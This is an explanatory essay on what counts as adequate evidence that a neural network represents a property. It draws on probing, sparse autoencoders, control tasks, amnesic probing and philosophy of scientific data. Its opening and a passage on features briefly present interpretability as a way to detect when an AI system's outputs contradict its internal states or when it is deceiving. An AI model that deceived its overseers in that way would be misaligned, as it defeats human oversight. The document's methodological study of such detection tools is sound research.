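# What counts as adequate evidence for claims about what a neural network represents internally

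## What does it mean to say that a neural network represents something?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its builders choose the layout and the training procedure, and training then automatically adjusts its numerical settings (the weights) until the outputs are good. The finished network may work very well, but it comes with no explanation of how it works. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to supply one. Its findings often take the form "the network represents X", where X might be the language of a text, the state of a board game, or whether a sentence is true. Some researchers hope to use such findings to detect when a system's output contradicts what its internal states indicate. Relying on the findings in this way requires knowing what "represents"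 means, and that is less clear than it looks.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A network does its arithmetic in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them according to its weights and passes on a new list. These numbers are activations, and a neuron is one position in the list. Real lists often run to thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the idea. Suppose a layer produces these activations for four short texts:

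| Text | Activation | Projection onto (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| French A | (2, −1, 0.5) | 1.6 |
| French B | (0.5, 1, 2) | 1.9 |
| English A | (1, 0, −1) | −0.2 |
| English B | (−1, 2, 1) | 0.2 |

No single neuron separates the languages. The first neuron, for instance, gives 2 and 0.5 for the French texts and 1 and −1 for the English ones, so no cut-off on it separates them. A direction assigns each neuron a fixed weight, and the projection is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. For French A, the projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6. Any cut-off on the projection between 0.2 and 1.6 separates the languages perfectly, and someone who found this pattern in a real network would be tempted to call the direction "the French direction".

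Researchers use several tools to find and test representations. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains that the autoencoder approximately rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of these directions. Only a few dictionary entries, called latents, are active at a time, and researchers assign meanings to them afterwards. An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation, made to see what changes downstream. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, and by mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders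 on networks with billions of weights.

### More features than neurons

Why look at directions at all, when the neurons are right there? Partly because many neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks pack in more features than they have neurons. (A feature, for now, is a property that a network represents. The word will need more attention below.)

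Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how this can happen by training very small networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

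This arrangement causes interference between features. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at full strength also produces a reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbouring direction, even when the neighbouring features are absent. If features rarely occur together, the network can tolerate or filter out most of this noise. The arrangement works better in larger spaces because, although a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

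Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their results from toy models carried over to real networks, and researchers still disagree about how common superposition is. If it does occur, a small positive reading along the French direction may come entirely from another feature whose direction overlaps with it.

### The vehicle and its content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content, and the phrase "the French direction" conflates the two. The vehicle is the internal state that represents something, here a pattern of activation along (0.6, 0, 0.8). The content is what that state is about, here that the text is in French. On a city map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the streets are the content.

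In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers use "feature" for both the vehicle of a representation (the part of the network that represents) and its content (what it represents). The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* found both uses in one influential article on image networks, where features are sometimes parts of the network, "connected by weights", and sometimes things in the picture, such as a dog's head. The distinction matters because claims about vehicles and claims about content need different evidence. A vehicle is easy to find, since every direction in the network's activation space exists, including ones picked at random. Nearly all the difficulty lies in showing that a given vehicle has a given content.

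Machine learning also has a thin sense of "representation", in which any intermediate activation counts as one, so it is trivially true that a network has representations. *Use and usability* (2026) instead adopts "internal state" as a neutral term for something that may or may not qualify as a representation. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept the thin sense as engineering talk. They worry about people who move from it to claims about what a network's states are about, because correlation doesn't establish what a state is about.

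The reason comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose that a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and occasionally when the person sees a horse in bad light. We want to say that the state means "dog" and that the horse cases are mistakes. But if a state means whatever reliably causes it, then this one means "dog, or horse in bad light", and the horse cases are not mistakes. The French direction has the same problem. If an English restaurant menu full of French dish names scores 1.7, the network may be wrong about the language, or the direction may have represented French words all along.

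### Harding's three conditions

A good answer to Fodor's problem has to depend on what the rest of the system does with a state, not only on what triggers it. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns this idea into three conditions that an experimenter could test, at least in principle.

For a network to represent a property, its activations must carry information about it. Mutual information, *I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)*, is the uncertainty about property *Z* before looking at the activation *h*, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the texts are French, the starting uncertainty is one bit. A probe's average error on new texts (its cross-entropy loss) can't, in expectation, be smaller than the uncertainty that remains, so a loss of 0.1 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about whether a text is French. This doesn't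 show that the network uses the information, since something can carry information without using it, as smoke does about fire in an example from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024).

**Use.** The network must use that information to do its task. To test this, an experimenter reduces the information, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse. For French A, one could lower the projection from 1.6 to 0.9, halfway between the nearest French and English readings, which changes the activation to (1.58, −1, −0.06). A probe with its cut-off at 0.9 can then no longer classify the activation as French or English.

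Harding sees two difficulties here. First, nobody knows how the later layers decode the information, so the edit has to disrupt every plausible decoder, not just the experimenter's probe. Second, the same activation carries information about other properties. If the edit also damages information about the text's topic, for example, the output would get worse for a reason unrelated to the property being tested.

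**Misrepresentation.** It must be possible for the state to be wrong. If we push English A's projection up from −0.2 to 1.6, we get (2.08, 0, 0.44). If the network now handles the text as French, for instance by treating "chat" as a word for a cat, then the state is working as a false sign of French. This condition matters because many explanations of a network's failures claim that it got the answer wrong because it mistook the text for something else.

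Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition, and they are relative to a task. Specifying the task partly helps with the menu. If the task is translation and the high reading makes the network mishandle the English words, there is a fair case for calling the reading an error about the language. If the reading only helps the network spell the dishes correctly, "contains French words" looks like the better description. But a direction could pass all three tests on a narrow set of texts without settling which description is better.

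### When a representation would count as a belief

A network can represent the language of a text without believing anything. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for belief in the form of an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and that a large language model (the kind of network behind chatbots) uses when it produces text. They set four conditions, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

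Accuracy means that the tag is mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. Some earlier probes seemed to detect truth in a model's activations, but their training data contained no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had not been tracking truth.

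Coherence means that the tags are logically consistent and survive rephrasing, so a sentence and its denial should get opposite tags. Coherence alone is not enough to identify belief, because tags for "most Westerners believe this" would behave in much the same way. Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects, such as cities and the sizes of numbers. There is weak evidence that current models lack uniformity, since researchers found that the direction for truth seemed to differ between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

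The last condition, use, is close to Harding's but harder to check, because what a model should do with a belief depends on what else it is doing. In the paper's example, someone going out in the rain has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. Pushing the model's tag for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false should make it recommend the newspaper. The paper doesn't list misrepresentation separately, since anything that can mark a sentence as true can also mark a false one as true.

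The paper acknowledges that uniformity, unlike the other conditions, is included for researchers' benefit, because we couldn't do much with a representation that we had to find again for every topic. A model might track truth in a different way for each topic, and so fail this condition, yet still tell true from false just as well.

### Rival meanings of "feature"

Much of the literature makes claims about features, but the word has several definitions that call for different evidence. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, including arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", so a successful probe is sufficient evidence. The second counts only properties that humans understand, so the evidence must also show that people can recognise the property. This would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding network discovered before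 any chemist did. The third counts properties to which any sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards this definition, though they granted that it is slightly circular. Evidence for it would have to come from comparing many networks, including some that have not yet been trained.

Later papers define features differently. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) define a feature as a subspace of the (possibly transformed) activations, the simplest case being a direction. This definition is purely geometric and leaves open whether the subspace means anything. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* uses "feature" to mean a unit inside a sparse autoencoder. Training the autoencoder guarantees that such features exist, but their relation to the original network and to human concepts needs evidence.

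Researchers who write "we found a feature for refusal" might mean anything from a correlation to a discovery about networks in general. Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal, where a chatbot declines a request, to show how the evidence limits the claim. If a layer's activations predict refusals, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but it doesn't follow that the network represents it there. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers have shown that effect under the conditions tested, but they haven't yet found *the* refusal mechanism. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is always one correct way to divide a network into features. The best division may depend on whether someone wants to control the network, predict its behavior or detect when it is deceiving.

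### Do networks represent anything in fine detail?

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, thinks that much of this search rests on an assumption nobody has justified. Duede separates a functional sense of representation (an internal state that helps to produce behaviour) from a relational one (parts of the model correspond to parts of the world). Duede says that networks obviously represent in the functional sense, but that in the relational sense they are more like highly idealised scientific models. For example, physicists have simulated fluids with particles that move between points on a grid. The simulation gets the large-scale flow right, but it would be a serious mistake to conclude from it that real fluids contain a grid.

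A materials science team examined a network that predicts a property of chemical compounds and concluded that its early layers learned which elements were present and its later layers learned how they interact. Duede objects that stacking mathematical functions is not the same as building complex concepts out of simple ones, and that the team assumed the contents it claimed to find. Duede also argues that if every neuron contributes a little to everything, a small change to the training shifts all the contributions at once, so there is no reason to expect any one neuron to have a stable meaning.

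In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) holds that a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. The behaviour need not succeed. A traveller who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will get reliably lost, but is still using a map. Yetman argues that memorisation and table look-up can't explain everything that language models do, and that representation is the only viable explanation left. Experiments on the board game Othello also support this view. A network trained only to predict legal moves developed an internal record of the board, and editing the record affected the network's behaviour (*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, 2026).

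Duede's warning about single neurons still holds, but it has less force against directions, which mix many neurons. The empirical evidence Duede criticises is largely heat maps showing which parts of an image matter to a network. These are weaker evidence than an edit that changes behaviour in the way we would expect if the network represented the proposed content. Yetman shows at most that language models represent *some* things, and stays neutral on whether these are features of the world or only of text. Neither argument establishes whether a particular direction in a particular network stands for French, which has to be shown case by case.

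The difficulty is unusual for a science because it does not come from measurement error. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that observations of a network are exact and experiments on it are perfectly repeatable, but researchers still have to posit features they cannot observe, much as physicists posited subatomic particles. Anyone who has the network and the text can compute the same 1.6 for French A. Whether that number stands for French, for accented letters or for nothing in particular has to be inferred, because the data don't show it directly, and computing the number more precisely will not settle the question.

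## What do scientists require of evidence about things they cannot observe?

In *Saving the Phenomena*, Bogen and Woodward (1988) distinguished data from phenomena, and much of the later philosophical discussion of how scientists draw conclusions about things they can't see starts from that distinction. Data are the records an experiment produces, such as thermometer readings, photographs and test scores. Phenomena are the stable facts that scientists use those records to establish, such as the fact that lead melts at about 327 °C. A theory of how metals hold together should explain why lead melts near that temperature, but it doesn't have to explain why one thermometer read 327.9 °C on a particular afternoon.

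### Why one reading is not enough

A standard way to find the melting point is to put powdered lead in a very thin tube, with a temperature sensor fixed to the outside. When the lead begins to melt, the tube changes colour and the observer notes the temperature. The sensor is never at exactly the same temperature as the lead, the sample may contain impurities, and the observer may spot the change a moment late. So repeated readings differ slightly, even with good equipment. Woodward later wrote this as a formula:

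*dᵢ = f(M, uᵢ)*

Here *dᵢ* is the *i*-th reading, *M* is the quantity sought, *uᵢ* is everything else that affected that reading, and *f* is the way *M* and *uᵢ* combine.

Suppose that *M* is 327.5 °C and that five attempts give 327.1, 327.9, 327.4, 327.8 and 327.3. Their mean is 327.5, though real readings would rarely average out so neatly. The standard error, which indicates how far the mean is likely to be from the true value, is about 0.15. Taking the mean is a good method only if certain assumptions about the disturbances hold. Bogen and Woodward list the usual ones, which are that the disturbances act independently, are roughly equal in size, push readings up as often as down, and add together.

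Suppose that the thermometer always reads 2 degrees too high. The disturbance has two parts, a constant bias *b* and a random error *eᵢ*, so *dᵢ = M + b + eᵢ*. The mean of *n* readings is *M + b* plus the mean of the random errors. As *n* grows, the random part shrinks towards zero, typically in proportion to 1/√*n*, but *b* does not change. The five readings become 329.1, 329.9, 329.4, 329.8 and 329.3. Their mean is 329.5, and the standard error is still 0.15. Taking 500 readings would reduce the standard error to about 0.015, but the mean would still be about 2 degrees too high.

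The experimenter cannot detect the bias from the readings alone and has to find it another way, for instance by testing the thermometer on a substance with a known melting point or by comparing it with a thermometer that works on a different principle.

### Looking for a missing track

Everyone agreed that lead had a melting point, but the physicists who looked for weak neutral currents didn't yet know whether they existed. Weak neutral currents are interactions through the weak force, one of the four fundamental forces, that transfer no electric charge. A new theory predicted them, and two laboratories detected them in 1973.

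At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, researchers fired a beam of neutrinos into a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid in which charged particles leave visible tracks. A neutrino has no charge and so leaves no track, but when it strikes a proton or neutron it produces a short shower of charged fragments. In the familiar kind of collision, a charged particle called a muon also flies out and leaves a long straight track. In a neutral-current collision, a neutrino flies out instead, so the researchers looked for photographs with a shower and no muon. They took about 290,000 photographs and found roughly 100 candidates.

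Stray neutrons could produce the same picture. The beam knocked neutrons out of the surrounding equipment, and a neutron could enter the chamber without leaving a track, hit something and cause a shower with no muon. Nobody could calculate from theory how often this happened, so the team made several estimates using different assumptions. Each was questionable on its own, but together they set an upper limit on the number of neutron events, which persuaded many, though not all, of the physicists that neutrons couldn't account for every candidate. The candidates were also spread fairly evenly through most of the chamber, whereas neutrons should mostly have struck something near the walls.

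To establish that neutral currents exist, it was enough to show that neutrons could not have produced the whole set of photographs. This did not show whether any particular photograph was of a neutral current.

Some philosophers doubt that the distinction between data and phenomena is needed. Norelli, Votsis and Williamson (2025) report in *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning* that Clark Glymour objected that it either renames the statistician's distinction between a sample and a population or adds nothing to it. Norelli and colleagues keep the distinction but deny that theories deal only with phenomena. One of their examples is a network trained on lung scans, whose predictions about new scans researchers can check directly. These are fair points about how theories work, but a record still differs from what it is evidence for, and the neutron problem arose from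 that difference.

### Four standards for data

Neutral currents occur throughout nature, but usable photographs of them came from only a few laboratories with rare equipment. Experimenters accept such artificial conditions because they need data with certain properties. Bogen and Woodward describe most of these properties, and one comes mainly from the philosopher Sabina Leonelli.

**Accessibility** means that the data are open to perception and public inspection. *Data and Phenomena* (Woodward, 1989) roughly defines data as whatever registers on a recording device in an accessible form. Most neutrinos pass straight through the Earth, so physicists had to make some of them collide with something and leave tracks, and they needed enough collisions to support a statistical conclusion. Some of the CERN team at first preferred collisions between neutrinos and electrons, which are simpler and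 easier to tell from the background, but these were too rare.

**Reproducibility** means that the phenomenon recurs and that different methods detect it. Scientists prefer to look for the same phenomenon with better or different instruments, even if the new data look nothing like the old, and have little interest in copying an old experiment exactly. The other laboratory that detected neutral currents, NAL in the United States, used electronic detectors and took no bubble-chamber photographs. In its crucial run, physicists interpreted 8 of about 330 records as evidence for neutral currents.

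Agreement of this kind is good evidence because different things disturb the two methods. If the only thing they share is *M*, *M* is the obvious explanation when they agree. Suppose each method has a 1 in 10 chance of reporting something that isn't there. Both will do so together only 1 time in 100 if their errors are unrelated, but it could still be 1 in 10 if they have the same flaw. So researchers have to show that the two methods can go wrong separately before they rely much on agreement. And when an effect appears with only one specialised method, or changes greatly with the method, they should suspect that the method is producing it.

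**Shareability** means that people other than the original researchers can receive the data and use them as evidence. Leonelli (2015), in *What Counts as Scientific Data?*, counts an object as data if researchers treat it as potential evidence for a claim and can circulate it among people. On this view, a photograph, a table of numbers or a colony of mice can be data, and can stop being data when nobody uses it this way. Leonelli requires that data can be shared because establishing a scientific claim is a social activity, in which other people must be able to examine and assess the evidence.

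Anyone in the room can see a flash of light on a screen, but it isn't portable until somebody records it. Leonelli stresses that making data portable takes work. For example, biologists store DNA sequences in several file formats, and the choice of format affects who can use the sequences and for what. Bogen and Woodward described data as tied to the experiment that produced them, but Leonelli has shown that well-packaged biological data can serve as evidence in quite different research. Later users can't check the data for bias without knowing how they were produced, so a record of the procedure has to accompany them.

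**Control of error** means ruling out, or putting limits on, the other things that could have produced the data. CERN's work on the neutrons is one example. Researchers can also test the instrument, including when it is a person.

### Chadwick's blind test

In the 1920s Ernest Rutherford's group in Cambridge and Hans Pettersson's in Vienna disagreed about which elements give off protons when bombarded with alpha particles. Both groups had people watch a screen that flashed faintly when a particle struck it. Pettersson's assistants reported flashes from silicon and certain other elements, and Rutherford's did not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick went to Vienna and, while the assistants watched, secretly changed the equipment so that part of the time no particles could reach the screen.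 The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate whether the equipment was running normally or the particles were blocked.

In terms of the formula, Chadwick had set *M* to zero and the readings hardly changed, so they could not have been much evidence about *M*. He did not need to know why the assistants saw flashes that weren't there, or how human vision works, and this is typical. Bogen and Woodward point out that scientists trusted microscopes, with good reason, before anyone correctly understood how they form an image. Scientists could look at the same specimen with a different stain, or move something and see whether the image changed as expected.

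### Why a real signal should get clearer

Woodward compares the search for a phenomenon to picking out a signal in noise. Better instruments and tighter controls reduce the noise without changing the signal, so they should make a real signal easier to find and cause an apparent signal produced by the noise to fade.

Woodward's example of a fading signal is parapsychology. Suppose that people guess which of four symbols is on a hidden card. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time, but they score 30%. Putting up a screen should bring the score back to 25% if they were picking up hints from the experimenter's face, but should make no difference if they were reading minds. In that case, removing other distractions might improve the score. In real parapsychology experiments, the effects have tended to weaken as the measurements became more sensitive, which suggests that the effects were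 not real.

Critics of such an experiment only need to show that the experimenters hadn't ruled out the possibility that someone saw the experimenter's face, not that it happened. Some defenders of parapsychology complained that its critics had no unified explanation of the results, only a mixture of fraud, hints and chance. Bogen and Woodward reply that nothing needs a unified explanation until someone establishes a phenomenon.

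The test has a limit, because a better instrument can also make a bias clearer. With more readings, the faulty thermometer gives 329.5 more reliably. So the improvement has to include controls, such as the screen, that are aimed at particular alternative causes, and not just more data.

### Does anyone have to see it?

Twentieth-century empiricists gave observation a special place because it seemed more direct than inference, and therefore less open to distortion. Many philosophers have given up this view, and brain imaging shows why. An fMRI scanner applies magnetic pulses that make protons in the blood and other tissue give off radio signals. The signals from oxygen-rich blood fade at a different rate, and software uses this difference to estimate how much oxygen there is in each place. Researchers assume that blood just downstream of active neurons carries more oxygen, so they use the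 oxygen levels to estimate neural activity and colour in a picture of the brain. Although a person looks at the finished picture, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that observation is neither necessary nor sufficient for the access to the brain that researchers want. They need a suitable causal connection between the neurons and the records, and sound processing of those records. Chadwick's test supports a similar point, because people there observed with their own eyes and their observations were unreliable.

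Woodward changed his own definition of data accordingly. In 1989 he required data to be accessible to the human senses. By 2011 he defined data as "public records produced by measurement and experiment", a phrase that Norelli and colleagues quote. The later definition no longer mentions the senses but still requires data to be public, meaning that other people can inspect the record even if nobody can see the thing it is about.

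Woodward's later work also dealt with the worry that theory contaminates the data. Robert Millikan, who measured the charge of the electron using drops of oil, assumed that charge comes in equal units and that every electron has the same charge. Woodward thinks that an assumption does damage when it guarantees the result, and that Millikan's were harmless because the experiment could still have shown that he was wrong.

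### Good enough for what?

Evidence can meet these standards to different degrees. Bokulich and Parker (2021) argue in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose* that how much is enough depends on what the data are for. They consider data adequate if using them in a particular way, in particular circumstances, would achieve a particular purpose.

They give the example of a rain gauge that catches too little rain because of the wind. If the weekly readings add up to an annual total within 8% of the truth, they are adequate for someone who needs to be within 10%, but not for someone who needs to be within 5%. The second person might still be able to use them with good wind records and an equation for the lost rain. Someone who knew the true rainfall could use the same readings to estimate the wind. A single biased reading of 35 millimetres is also enough to show that more than 10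 millimetres fell.

Judging data by the purpose it will serve can make researchers stricter. Shaun Marcott and colleagues reconstructed global temperatures over the past 11,300 years from fossils, ice cores and similar records to find out how unusual recent temperatures are. As Bokulich and Parker explain, old records blur short warm spells. That would be harmless for many purposes, but here it makes the present look more exceptional than it is. The team therefore ran its method on artificial data with rapid temperature swings to see how much it missed. It then lowered its estimate of how much of the period was colder than recent temperatures from about 82% to about 72%.

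Whether the evidence for a claim about a neural network is adequate therefore depends partly on what the claim will be used for. A probe that mostly responds to French words may be adequate for sending emails to a French-speaking colleague, but it would be poor evidence that the network represents the language of a text.

### Applying the formula to a network

To apply Woodward's formula to a network, let *M* be what the network represents, for instance that a text is in French. A reading *d* is a probe score or a latent that someone has labelled "French". The disturbances *u* include the tool, the dataset, the analyst and the random seed, which fixes the random choices in training.

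This makes *d* more processed than a thermometer reading. *What distinguishes data from models?* (Leonelli, 2019) uses "data model" for data that researchers have arranged to represent a phenomenon. Recorded activations are plain data, while probe scores and labelled latents are closer to data models. Nearly all the error arises when researchers derive the scores or labels from the activations.

There is already evidence that each kind of disturbance matters, including the choice of dataset. To find out what a direction means, researchers often collect the texts that score highest on it and ask people what these have in common. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment on BERT, an early language model, in which people found very different meanings for the same directions depending on which dataset the texts came from. The network was the same throughout,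 so the change in *d* came from *u*.

Measurement tools can also be biased. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) documents six ways measurements went wrong in a research programme on how language models represent refusal and morality. In each case the tool returned a plausible number and no error message. One method for measuring how much a component contributes returned values as high as three times the true one in networks that rescale their activations at an unusual point. Running it on more texts wouldn't correct this bias. Each failure was established on only one or two of the four models studied, so the paper shows that such failures happen but not how common they are.

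*What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) recommends training several equally acceptable versions of a model that serves as a measuring instrument, and checking that they give the same measurements. Suppose a researcher trains five probes to detect French, varying only the random seed, and they classify new texts with accuracies of 93%, 95%, 94%, 95% and 93%. The mean is 94% and the spread is small. But if all the French texts came from a cookery website and all the English ones from a newspaper, the probes may have learned to detect food instead. Training more probes with different seeds can reduce random error but not the bias from the dataset, so testing the existing probes on French newspaper articles would be much more useful.

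The same goes for agreement between methods. A sparse autoencoder trained on those texts might well produce a latent that is active on the French ones. This would not independently confirm a representation of French, because both methods would have used the same recipes and could be detecting recipes rather than French.

### Where the comparison strains

A chemist gets a scatter of readings by repeating a measurement, but running the same text through the same network gives the same result every time. To get a scatter, researchers have to change the seed, the texts or the tool, and they have not agreed on what to vary or by how much. An error bar calculated across seeds covers only the uncertainty due to seeds, although readers may take it for the uncertainty of the whole claim.

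It is also less clear what *M* is. Lead has one melting point at a given pressure, and chemists agree on what the term means. Interpretability researchers use "feature" in several senses, so two teams with different results may not be disagreeing, just as measurements of lead's melting point and boiling point don't contradict each other.

Even with an agreed definition, *M* might change over time. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that what a model represents as factual can change as a conversation goes on. If a probe for truth gives different results at the start and the end, the probe may be unreliable, or it may be correctly tracking a network that has changed. Researchers can deal with this by narrowing their claim, for instance to the first reply, but this is a drawback because a phenomenon is supposed to recur in many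 situations.

Different values of *M* can also produce the same *d*. Atmospheric scientists have this problem when they try to use the light air absorbs to work out which gases are present at which heights, since different mixtures can absorb light in very similar ways. Norelli and colleagues describe using a physical theory to calculate what each possible mixture would look like. Interpretability researchers have no comparable theory for calculating what activations a network would have if it represented French, as opposed to French words or accented letters.

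The most serious problem is with the assumption that *d* depends on *M*. The temperature of the lead helps cause the thermometer reading. But if Harding is right that a network represents something only if it uses the information, then whether the network represents French depends partly on what its later layers do, and a probe reads the activations before those layers have run. If someone replaced all the later layers with random numbers, the network would no longer use the information about French, but the probe would still give 1.6.

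## Does reading information out of a network show that the network uses it?

Probing is one of the oldest ways to look for a representation. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) explains it with parts of speech. A researcher runs sentences such as "The cat meows for dinner" through a language model and saves the activations that one layer produces at each word. Someone labels each word's part of speech (here determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun). The researcher then trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from the activations without changing the network's weights, and tests it on sentences outside its training data.

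The last step matters even for a linear probe, which is only a weighted sum with a cut-off. With the four texts and three neurons that produced the French direction, a linear probe can fit any labels, even ones chosen by tossing a coin, so a perfect score on the training texts would not be evidence that the neurons carry information about the labels.

A high score on new sentences is stronger evidence, but it still has several possible explanations. The network may represent parts of speech and use them. The probe may have learned to work out parts of speech on its own, from activations that only identify the words. Or the activations may contain information about parts of speech that the network does not use.

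### When the probe does the work

Activations often preserve most of the information in the input, so a powerful enough probe can compute a great deal from them. Davies and Khakzar give the extreme example of some captioning systems, which attach a language model to an already trained image network and train the language model to describe the pictures. The language model is technically a probe on the image network, but nobody would conclude that the image network represents English grammar.

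Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might get tag 12 in every sentence. Grammar is no help in predicting these tags. A probe can only identify each word and memorise its tag, and testing on new sentences doesn't expose this, because most of the words in them also occur in the training sentences. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

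*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task*

On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. This probe could memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that the layer encodes grammar. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

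Selectivity also complicated a claim about where ELMo represents parts of speech. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The probes may have been more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there.

Low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe is bad, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations can't contain the answers to a random task. A random tag depends only on the word, and activations carry information about which word it is, so a probe that is good at extracting information may do well on both the real task and the random one. The paper's own probe scored 74% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

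Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them around the specific shortcut they are worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

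### Information that the network does not need

Controls of this kind can show that the information comes from the network. They can't show that the network does anything with it.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained probes to tell past from present on a separate set of sentences. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate when the network had trained only on past-tense sentences and 82.9% accurate when it had trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

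Much of this information came from word vectors, lists of numbers that already contained grammatical information from earlier training on other text. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, the two scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. Both were still above the 50% expected from guessing, and the network that did not need tense carried about as much information about it as the other.

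Ravichander and colleagues showed this more clearly with an artificial task, which was to determine whether two strings of *a*s and *b*s began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* into a random half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, yet probes could detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer units encoded less of this irrelevant information.

Neuroscientists had already met the same problem. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers can use activity in many parts of the visual system to decode the category of an object someone is looking at, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it.

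### Removing the property

One way to test Harding's use condition is to remove the information and see whether the network gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the direction or directions it relied on from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations to the part of BERT that predicts words.

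The repetition is necessary because deleting one direction may leave the information available along another. Suppose we delete the French direction, (0.6, 0, 0.8), from the four texts. The direction (0.8, 1, −0.6) is at right angles to it, so the deletion doesn't change readings along this second direction. Those readings are 0.3 and 0.2 for the French texts and 1.4 and 0.6 for the English ones, so a cut-off of 0.45 still separates the languages perfectly. Perfect separation becomes impossible only after we delete the second direction too. Researchers still need to be warned about this, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) does so in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

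Deleting directions does damage whatever they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random ones. Before any deletion, BERT's word predictions were about 94% accurate. (The figure is so high because BERT could see the word it had to predict.)

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after deleting the property | Word prediction after deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
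| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Grammatical relation (41 types) | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The result for parts of speech is good evidence that the network uses that information. For phrase starts, a probe was far more accurate than the 59% expected from always giving the most common answer, but deleting the information did not hurt the network's performance. Across all six properties in the study, probe accuracy had no meaningful correlation with how much the network's performance depended on the property.

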